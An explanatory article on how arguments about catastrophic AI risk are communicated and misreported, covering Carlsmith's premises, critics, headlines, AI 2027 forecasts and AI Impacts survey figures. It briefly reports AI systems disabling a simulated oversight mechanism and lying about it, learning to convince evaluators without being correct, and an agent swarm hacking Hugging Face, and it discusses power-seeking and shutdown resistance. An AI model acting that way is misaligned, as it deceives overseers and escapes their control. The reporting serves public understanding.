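# Accurate public communication of catastrophic AI risk arguments

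## The arguments and the routes by which they spread

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's future prospects. The worry is about as old as computing (Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced it), but for decades it stayed among specialists. Since about 2014 it has reached a far larger public, but few of those people read the arguments in the original sources. They see them in a headline, a forwarded post, a paragraph of a government report or a translated summary. Communication about the risk is accurate when it leaves its audience with a belief that agrees with what the evidence and the sources support, which is hard to achieve because the risk has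 not come about and experts dispute it.

### The main argument and who disputes it

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the case for expecting it into six premises, with 2070 as the date by which they would all come true. Condensed to five and put plainly, they are:

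1. People will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at work such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make and carry out plans. They will have strong incentives to do so.
2. Building such systems with goals that match ours will be much harder than building ones that merely look good enough to deploy.
3. Some systems whose goals differ from ours will seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.
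4. People will fail to stop them, and nearly all of humanity will lose its power for good.
5. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The claim about power separates this argument from ordinary worries about faulty machines. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid being cleaned up. A capable AI system, by contrast, would have a reason to work against people who wanted to stop it from pursuing its goal.

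He also makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole is the product of the parts. Someone who gives each of his six premises an 80 percent chance ends up at about 26 percent for the catastrophe, and so can think the conclusion unlikely even though every premise seems likely.

Some critics reject the arguments' starting premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough to limit the risk even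 if the systems' goals aren't right.

People also disagree, on more technical grounds, about whether those goals will go wrong badly enough to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote for policymakers and published in February 2026, gives a simple example of a goal going wrong. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) grants that goals will go somewhat wrong, but he gives such cases little weight because many come from very simple systems and language models show a good grasp of what people want. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is weaker evidence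 than it looks, since an answer about a hypothetical plan does not show what an agent will do once it has a goal and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a more realistic result, in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct.

Thorstad's main target is the premise about power. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue it, because agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others to gain power. Money would serve many of his own goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank to get it. The argument also requires the stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that humanity never recovers. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems offered for this claim establish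 it. The claim could still be true even if he is right about the arguments.

Other critics expect people to notice problems and intervene. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and analyses it with two others that circulate in popular media. One of these, the Distraction Argument, disputes none of the premises. Its proponents say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. The paper also reports that hardly any scholarly publications set out the sceptical position rigorously. So at least until 2025, the public was likely to encounter the sceptical case in interviews and opinion pieces, while the case for the risk was likely to be backed by a book or long report. A few critics also doubt the final premise. Thorstad notes that one could deny that a future without humanity is a catastrophe,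 for instance if wiser successors took our place.

Other versions of the argument do not involve a machine rebelling. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibilities that people deliberately release highly autonomous systems and that AI gradually gains economic, cultural and governmental influence.

The misuse argument is that people who intend mass harm could use AI to cause it, so it requires no assumption about AI systems' goals. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the RAND Corporation, gives the usual example in Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*: tools that help scientists plan experiments could also reduce the time and expertise someone needs to develop a dangerous pathogen.

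### Five kinds of statement

Few people who repeat an argument about catastrophic AI risk include all its premises. They usually pass on a sentence or two, which may be a causal argument, a probability, a report of expert opinion, a report of a test or incident, or a policy demand. These can sound similar, but they need different evidence.

"A system with the wrong goals would resist shutdown, because it could not reach its goal once it was off" is a causal argument. It depends on reasons for each link, and one good counterexample can refute a link, as Thorstad tries to do with his bank example.

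Nobody can check Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent for an existential catastrophe by 2070 against a record of past AI catastrophes. Readers therefore need to know whose judgement it is, what event and date it refers to, and how firmly he holds it. Carlsmith called the figure "highly-unstable", and thirteen months later he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

Reports of expert opinion are evidence of what experts believe, but even a perfect survey would not settle how dangerous AI is. AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) were asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that the biggest risk is people ruling it out as impossible, and another that "the current approach does not lead to general AI at all". Before generalizing from such answers to what "experts think", one has to know who was asked, how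 many replied and how the question was worded.

The set-up is the most important detail in an account of a test or an incident. In one laboratory study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Someone who hears only what the models did will probably imagine that they did it unprompted, in real use.

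Another category is policy demands, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. A demand needs evidence that the measure would work and a judgement that its benefits outweigh its harms, and findings about risk provide neither. Australia's Department of Industry notes on its web page *International AI safety report 2026* that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. A reader could accept every finding in it and still oppose a pause. Retellings can turn a policy demand into a report of expert opinion. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that "more than 30,000 experts" signed the 2023 letter, although anyone could sign it.

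### The routes

One document can reach people by several routes. The safety report draws on more than 800 references, most of which its readers will never open. The Australian government summarised it for officials and the public. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine for people who work in information technology, also covered it, including its finding that AI systems could not yet bring about a loss of control and that the evidence did not show when they might. These versions differ in length, and the next person to pass the report on may work from the shortest.

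Researchers mostly spread the arguments by citing one another. When Thorstad restates Carlsmith's premises, he adds labels and drops the conditional form, and he discloses both changes in a footnote. Anyone who copies his list without the footnote will pass on a slightly different argument from Carlsmith's. Policy documents compress the arguments further. The *Singapore Consensus*, for example, cites seven papers for a single sentence about replication, resistance to shutdown and similar abilities.

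News organisations select material from all of this and from each other. Guerra's warning, for example, reached Romanian readers through a Mediafax article that retold, in Romanian, a piece from the American magazine WIRED. Volunteers also translate a good deal, especially essays and video subtitles.

Links and posts can spread without an editor's approval. DiResta and Kleinfeld (2025), in *For Expertise to Matter, Nonpartisan Institutions Need New Communications Strategies*, describe how algorithms, accounts with many followers and niche creators have displaced the press as gatekeepers in the United States. They cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 38 percent of Americans said they checked the news regularly in 2022, down from 51 percent in 2016. Many of the rest come across public issues while consuming entertainment. DiResta and Kleinfeld are writing about expertise in general, but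 an argument in five conditional steps seems a poor fit for a medium that they say rewards immediacy and emotional connection.

Books and video leave more room to explain an argument. A researcher can also supply several formats at once, as with Carlsmith's report, which came with a video presentation, slides and an audio version.

Campaign groups, by contrast, tend to write briefly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, deliberately kept its 2023 statement on extinction to one sentence. Companies are unusual because they build the systems they warn about. In a survey of essays on AI's direction and dangers, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) counts fourteen voices, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Readers might take an essay from a company as testimony from people with inside knowledge or as an attempt to influence regulation, and it can be both.

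### From 2014 to September 2026

The argument began to spread publicly with *Superintelligence*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. In a case study for REF 2021, Britain's assessment of university research, Oxford credited the book with consolidating the arguments and developing many core concepts of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Oxford had an interest in claiming this influence, but the book's reach is easier to confirm. It became a best-seller despite being, in the words of The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), "a dense meditation". Distortions of Bostrom's ideas soon followed. Brundage complained in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, that mischaracterisations of them abounded. In an exchange around MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk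 of Artificial Intelligence*, a critic who disagreed with Bostrom's defenders on much else agreed with them that the media had misrepresented the implications of his work.

The 2015 open letter was mild. Leaders in AI, together with legal, economic and risk experts, called for "robust and beneficial" development after a private conference, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre. The conference produced a list of research priorities, and the signatories did not ask anyone to stop. The tone had changed by 2023, when the pause letter appeared and the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

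Attention to catastrophic AI risk then declined. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked why everyone had stopped talking about the subject. Attention returned in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another coordinated and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal later recounted the episode for lay readers in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. In September, warnings from inside the industry drew wide coverage. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

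### Risk communication research

Research on how warnings reach people long predates public warnings about AI. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defines risk communication as exchanging information so that people can decide well about a possible harm. Much early science communication assumed that people disagree with experts because they lack facts, and that supplying the facts would resolve the disagreement. Scholars call this the information-deficit model, and they abandoned it after studies of real audiences showed something more complicated. *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues, 2016) argues that the model survives among scientists partly because their training leads them to expect audiences to process information rationally. Fischhoff's *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (1995) calls most of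 the field's mistakes natural, "even intelligent ones". The model also leaves out what the public might know. Researchers distinguish estimated risk, which analysts work out from data and models, from perceived risk, which is how dangerous something seems to the people who face it. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed research on this difference in 1987 and found "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes, according to Undark's *To Sway Science Skeptics, First Listen to Them* (2018). Experts rely on mental shortcuts too, and the public can have legitimate concerns that an expert assessment misses. Analysts can measure the gap between estimated and perceived risk for a familiar hazard such as road accidents, but any estimate for an AI catastrophe is itself largely a judgement. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, also featured by Mediafax, objects that people often discuss human extinction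 without any quantifiable evidence.

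## What makes a statement of risk accurate, and what makes it sensational

Even when the size of a risk is a matter of judgement, people can check whether a warning about it gets the evidence and the experts right. A message about the risk is accurate if it passes five tests, which Carlsmith's estimate of about 5 percent illustrates:

1. Its words are true. Carlsmith did publish a report in 2021 and did give that figure for an existential catastrophe by 2070.
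2. It attributes the claim to the people who hold it. "Researchers put the risk at 5 percent" turns one man's estimate into a consensus.
3. Its strength matches the source. "Carlsmith warns that AI will destroy humanity" turns one chance in twenty into a certainty, and "Carlsmith dismisses the risk" errs the other way.
4. It keeps the claim's conditions and time span. Without the date 2070, 5 percent could mean the risk this decade or the risk for all time.
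5. It leaves the right overall impression. Someone could quote the 5 percent perfectly and still mislead people by omitting that Carlsmith later raised it to more than 10 percent.

Names, probabilities, conditions and dates all limit a claim, and an editor can check these qualifiers against the source. The overall impression a claim leaves is harder to check because it depends on what readers end up believing, and sometimes the only way to find that out is to ask them.

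Accuracy differs from fidelity, which is how much of a source's content survives in a later version. Someone who quotes word for word the claim that 30,000 experts signed the 2023 pause letter is faithful to the source but repeats its mistake. Accuracy also differs from neutrality. A campaigner who wants a pause can describe the evidence correctly, and a reporter with no opinion can mislead through false balance, which is giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or the spread of expert opinion does not justify it.

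A cautious statement can also be inaccurate. Adding "might" and "some fear" to every sentence misreports a source who is nearly certain.

### Alarm and reassurance

Sensationalism is selection, wording or emphasis that arouses more emotion or certainty than the evidence supports. A frightening message is therefore not sensational if the evidence is frightening too. For example, "A swarm of AI agents hacked another company in July 2026" is alarming and true. A true story about chatbot rules would be sensational if it ran under a picture of a killer robot. People who disagree about the evidence will also disagree about which warnings are sensational.

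Calm statements can fail the tests as well. On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization posted on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission" of the new coronavirus in Wuhan. The post named its source and called the investigations preliminary. But the investigators had had little time, and many readers would take a lack of clear evidence to mean that the virus did not spread between people. The post also left out what a WHO official said at a briefing the same day, that limited spread between people was possible, especially within families. Six days later a leading Chinese government adviser confirmed that the virus was passing from person to person, and on 23 January the authorities locked down Wuhan.

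An accurate post would have been more worrying, because it would have said that the virus might spread between people and that nobody yet knew whether it did. Reports about AI can go wrong in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, but that it was uncertain when they might. A writer who passes on only the first, reassuring part says nothing false but hides the uncertainty.

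### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". It gives no probability or date and proposes no specific measure. It compares AI with nuclear war only as something that deserves attention. People who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign, since even a small chance might justify a global effort.

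Many retellings turned this claim about priority into one about size, starting with the organisation's own. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023) made much the same change. In the Daily Mail, Allen's *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’* appeared with the line "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'", whose inner quotation marks suggest that the signatories used those words, though the statement does not contain them. *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* went furthest, reporting that AI could create "as high a risk of killing off humankind" as nuclear war and pandemics. This is a comparison of probabilities, which the statement does not make.

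It is hard to blame newspapers alone for misreporting the statement, since a headline writer could have followed the press release faithfully and still got it wrong. The statement is also easy to misread, because people seldom call for a global priority over something they think negligible. Even a sympathetic blogger, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalled the signatories as saying that AI posed a "significant risk" of extinction, which most of them may well have believed but the statement did not say.

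Other outlets added a timeframe or a demand. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opened with a warning that AI models "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us" and that it was time to impose limits. Many signatories would have agreed, but the statement they signed gave no timeframe and didn't call for limits.

Short and accurate versions were possible. LBC's *Artificial intelligence warning over human extinction* (2023) reported a call to treat the risks "with the same urgency as nuclear war", which keeps the comparison about priority. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority*, for Australia's ABC, put nearly the whole claim into the headline, including the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. That headline passes the tests, but his later description of the creators of AI as "screaming in unison" does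 not.

Attribution varied too. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers", whereas Allen called them "more than 350 experts". Calling them all "experts" obscures the fact that executives who sell AI have commercial interests that a university researcher may lack.

### The title of the 2025 book

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a conditional. They do not claim that anyone will build "it", a superintelligence that far surpasses people, and in the book they limit the conditional to systems built with anything like present techniques and understanding. In the publisher's description, the claim that AI will end humanity has another condition, "unless we change course", and allows a time span of "years or decades".

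Within those limits, they mean it literally. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes their line "We do not mean that as hyperbole," then describes them as believing that AI research "will inevitably produce superintelligent machines" and that these will inevitably kill everyone. The second half is a fair summary, but the first removes the "if" from their claim. The review's own subtitle calls the book a proposal to outlaw such research, which they would have no reason to propose if they thought no ban could prevent superintelligence.

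Softening the claim would misreport it just as badly. "Two researchers worry that AI may pose serious risks" is weaker than the claim itself. Yudkowsky said in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) that people "have a long history of not wanting to sound alarmist" and that someone had to say what was happening.

Most experts do not accept that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Surveyed AI researchers typically give extinction a much lower probability, and Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, says that Yudkowsky and Soares do not represent the scientific consensus. Kraus (2025) states his objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. It is therefore accurate to write "Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die", but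 not "scientists have found that superintelligence would kill everyone". The book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits "we argue that", although the names on the cover partly indicate that the claim is the authors' own.

Shariatmadari also reports that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a reason to trust his confidence less, but it does not refute his argument, and Shariatmadari concludes that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Readers who find the book's argument sound will consider its title plain speaking, while those who agree with Kraus will consider it sensational because it creates far more certainty than the evidence supports.

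### *AI 2027*: scenario and forecast

The confusion over *AI 2027* was mostly about dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which an invented company automates its own research and reaches superhuman AI in 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone by 2030. *AI 2027* presents this story as "one of many possible futures". As with Carlsmith's chain of premises, a forecaster can think such a scenario is the most plausible single story and still expect events to go differently.

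AI 2027 is a forecast as well as a work of fiction. It describes its scenario as a "best guess", gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal and expresses the hope that readers will later check its predictions. Journalists who treated it as a forecast were right about that, but they mistook 2027 for a confident prediction.

It was their modal year, the year they thought most likely. A mode can fall well before a median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the event has happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to the years before 2027, 20 percent to 2027, 12 percent to 2028, 8 percent to 2029 and 50 percent to all later years combined, with no later year above 8 percent. Their mode is 2027 and their median is the end of 2029. They think there is a 70 percent chance that the event will not have happened by the end of 2027.

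*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, which Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, posted in early 2026, lists his and Daniel Kokotajlo's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define there as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all tasks:

| When they held the view | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
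| April 2025, on publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing, but by publication it was no longer the median of anyone in this table. The authors bear some responsibility for the confusion. They put the year in the title, and Lifland concedes that they did not report their old medians "very prominently". The scenario also calls the rise to superhuman AI over the course of 2027 "roughly our median guess". This seems to refer to the pace of the change, since the passage adds that it could go up to five times faster or slower, but a reader could easily think it refers to the date. The authors did not add a note near the top explaining that 2027 was the mode until November 2025.

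When Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published a new model, several newspapers reported a delay. The Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, but its article said the new forecast included no guess for when AI might destroy humanity. The old date was a plot point in one of the original scenario's two endings. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the group had thought autonomous AI research would "likely occur by 2027", though it also quoted Kokotajlo's correction. Lifland complains that reporters compared the mode of the old forecast with a different statistic from the new model. He adds that the Guardian and others presented the default display on the group's forecasting website as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's settings. These complaints concern the strength of claims and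 their attribution, and reporters could have avoided both errors by checking which statistic each number was and whose view it represented.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent.

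In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a system that a company would rather have alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Their forecast changed mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development down.

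This forecast is disputed too. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who takes the danger seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing far less on real work than such forecasts imply. A forecast should be reported with both the date it predicts and the date it was made, because forecasts can change quickly. The account that the scenario was "postponed" went out of date within months.

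### Informing and persuading

Most people who warn about AI want to change what others do, and much of the advice on communicating science would help them, because it tells them to be persuasive, be engaging and tell stories. *Five rules for evidence communication* (Blastland, Freeman and colleagues, 2020), an article in Nature, grants that this "often works" but warns that it is dangerous. The Cambridge researchers who wrote it study how people respond to evidence, and they aim to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. If an audience understands everything about a proposed pause in AI development and opposes it, a communicator who wanted to inform them has succeeded, while one who wanted their support has failed.

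Their first rule is to inform rather than persuade. The second is to offer balance without false balance, which according to Effectiviology's *Evidence Communication* means presenting all the significant perspectives and making clear how well the evidence supports each. The Communication Initiative's summary relays the tip of putting pros and cons in a table instead of discussing them in the text. The third rule is to disclose uncertainties, and the fourth is to state the quality of the evidence, for example by giving a study's sample size. For an AI warning, that could mean telling readers whether a claim rests on an experiment, a survey or one person's judgement. The last rule is to warn people in advance about likely misconceptions. The note about the modal year in *AI 2027* gives such a warning, but it was added more than seven months after the first readers saw the scenario.

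The rules are stricter than the five tests. An advocate who argues only for a pause breaks the first rule, but can pass every test by saying who holds each claim, keeping the qualifiers, and including anything that would change the audience's understanding of the risk.

Some people think an emergency changes what communicators owe their audience, just as someone who sees a fire shouts rather than listing reasons for and against leaving. If AI could kill everyone within a few years, a balanced account that leaves people unmoved could be a serious failure. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes a related dispute among people who already accept the danger. The moderates think a careful tone keeps universities, companies and governments listening. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, thinks the public is tired of hedged messages and might respond to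 a clear one. Both sides say what they honestly believe, so their dispute is about bluntness, which the five tests allow. It is harder to judge a communicator who leaves out a fact because it would weaken the call to act.

The usual argument against sensationalism is that people find out they were misled and stop believing the source. In *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information*, Egger, as president of Switzerland's National Research Council, concluded from the pandemic that researchers lose trust when they seem to be pursuing a mission of their own. *AI 2027* may be an example. After Kokotajlo's dates slipped, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been "sold a bill of goods". Marcus is a long-standing critic of the scenario, and its uncertainty had not been hidden.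 If Marcus describes Krishnan's reaction fairly, it suggests that an audience can feel deceived when a qualifier was available but hard to find.

Experiments support a narrower claim, that candour does little harm to trust. In five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range made people less sure of the number but did little to their trust in its source. Researchers at the same Cambridge centre later gave people either a persuasive text modelled on government messages or a version that set out the pros, cons and uncertainties. Times Higher Education's *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?* describes the topics as COVID-19 vaccines and a new nuclear power station. According to The Communication Initiative's *Transparent Communication of Evidence Does Not Undermine Public Trust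 in Evidence*, the balanced versions did not substantively reduce trust in the message or its source. None of these experiments involved human extinction or tested what happens when an audience discovers that something was left out.

The reply about trust also weakens as the deadline gets closer, because someone who expects people to lose control of AI within a year may not care much about their reputation in five years. But the dispute over the dates in *AI 2027* broke out within nine months of publication, so an omission can come to light while the campaign still needs its audience. Urgency is also easy to claim. People who think that slowing AI would cause deaths by delaying new medicines could use the same argument to justify leaving out the dangers of AI. The public would then hear selective messages from both sides and have little means of telling which emergency was real.

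An urgent message can still include its caveats. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, but they also give ranges, state their assumption that nobody slows development down, and warn of possible errors in the modelling. The update's title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out the ranges, the assumption and the warning.

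## Stating probabilities and reporting what experts think

One of the most repeated statistics about AI is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction. It comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Campaigners overstated the result, and a rebuttal of their claim also contained an error.

### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

For its survey, AI Impacts invited 4,271 people who had published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 responded. Three questions concerned disaster. For one, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) would exist at some point. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

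In the other two, AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause differed. It was "future AI advances" in one version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the other. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported the medians, the answers of the person in the middle when everyone lines up from lowest to highest:

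| Question | People who answered | Median | Share giving 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 149 | 5% | under half |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | at least half |

The 48 percent figure therefore comes from the question about extremely bad outcomes, which assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. A quarter of the people who answered that question put the chance at zero. "Half" best fits the question about control, where the median of 10 percent means that at least half of the 162 respondents answered 10 percent or more. The median for the question about AI advances in general was 5 percent, so fewer than half can have answered 10 percent or more.

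These results are odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it would be inconsistent to give it a higher probability than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Grace called the result weird and suggested that it might have occurred because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent.

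In 2023 Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made the figure the main argument of a popular talk. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes the version on Harris's website, which says that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent or greater chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". This version mentions loss of control but omits disempowerment, so it counts respondents who imagined people surviving without power as fearing extinction. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time that, according to half of the field's researchers, AI had a 10 percent or greater chance of wiping out humanity. He left out both disempowerment and the cause, so his sentence describes the question about AI advances in general, for which the claim was false.

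Retellings also exaggerated the sample size. According to Sundin, the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times of "over 700 top academics", although most of the 738 respondents were never asked about people failing to control AI. An accurate version, though much harder to use in a talk, would have said that about half of 162 machine learning researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that people would fail to control AI and that extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power would follow.

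### Criticisms of the survey

Sundin's main objection is that 162 answers from 4,271 invitations make a response rate of 4 percent, but this counts everyone who never saw the question as having declined to answer it. AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it can cover more topics, according to its *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 round. On average, 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. The response rate that matters for 2022 is therefore the survey's overall 17 percent. With only 162 people answering, though, chance alone could shift a share of 50 percent by about eight points in either direction.

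Sundin's complaint about selection is stronger. Campaigners could choose between two similar questions and picked the one whose median answer was twice as high.

Most of the people invited did not respond, and they may have had different views from those who did. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by offering $50 and by describing the topic in the 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It concedes that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but only about 10 percent of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little also gave a median of 5 percent. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the result, but it is also a reason to trust the number less as a forecast, since some respondents could not remember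 ever considering the question.

Other critics spoke to Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, whose headline makes a stronger claim than the article does. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to the survey, speculated that junior people with less e-mail would be more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that seniority had little effect on the estimates of extremely bad outcomes in the 2023 data. Mitchell's other complaint, that the survey included none of the conferences that specialise in AI ethics, still stands, even though AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023.

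Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought the questions took the perspective of people who already feared extinction. He pointed to the questions that assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. His criticism is fair when people quote the 48 percent without stating that assumption, but the two questions about extinction or disempowerment did not make it. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because AI Impacts had not specified how AI would cause extinction. Respondents who gave the same number may have had different events in mind.

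AI Impacts has also received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that her group's beliefs about the risk vary more than people think, and that she has written about the arguments against expecting extinction.

Two weaknesses are harder to answer. Calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead, because nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges this, and that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. The answer format may also matter. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that it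 knows of only one study that found this effect, and that someone who means one in a million would be more likely to enter 0 or 1 percent than 5. That seems right for most respondents, but such a large effect still suggests that many people do not have a settled probability.

### How a median of 5 percent became something else

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, and 2,778 researchers responded. The general question, about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances, had a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. This time several reporters made errors that understated the risk estimates. IT Brew (2024) called 5 percent the "average estimate", and IFLScience called it the mean, which was about three times as high. Gizmodo reported that leading scientists gave a 5 percent chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The median on the question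 about humans failing to control AI was again 10 percent, so Gizmodo combined the wording of one question with the result of another.

People can also misread "median 5 percent" as "5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe", a mistake that AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) had already warned against. Suppose eleven researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent. The median is the middle (sixth) answer, 5 percent. The mean is the total, 176, divided by eleven, or 16 percent.

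| What a reporter might write about the eleven | Whether it is right |
|---|---|
| "The median estimate was 5 percent." | Yes |
| "Most gave 5 percent or more." | Yes, eight of them did |
| "The mean estimate was 5 percent." | No, it was 16 percent |
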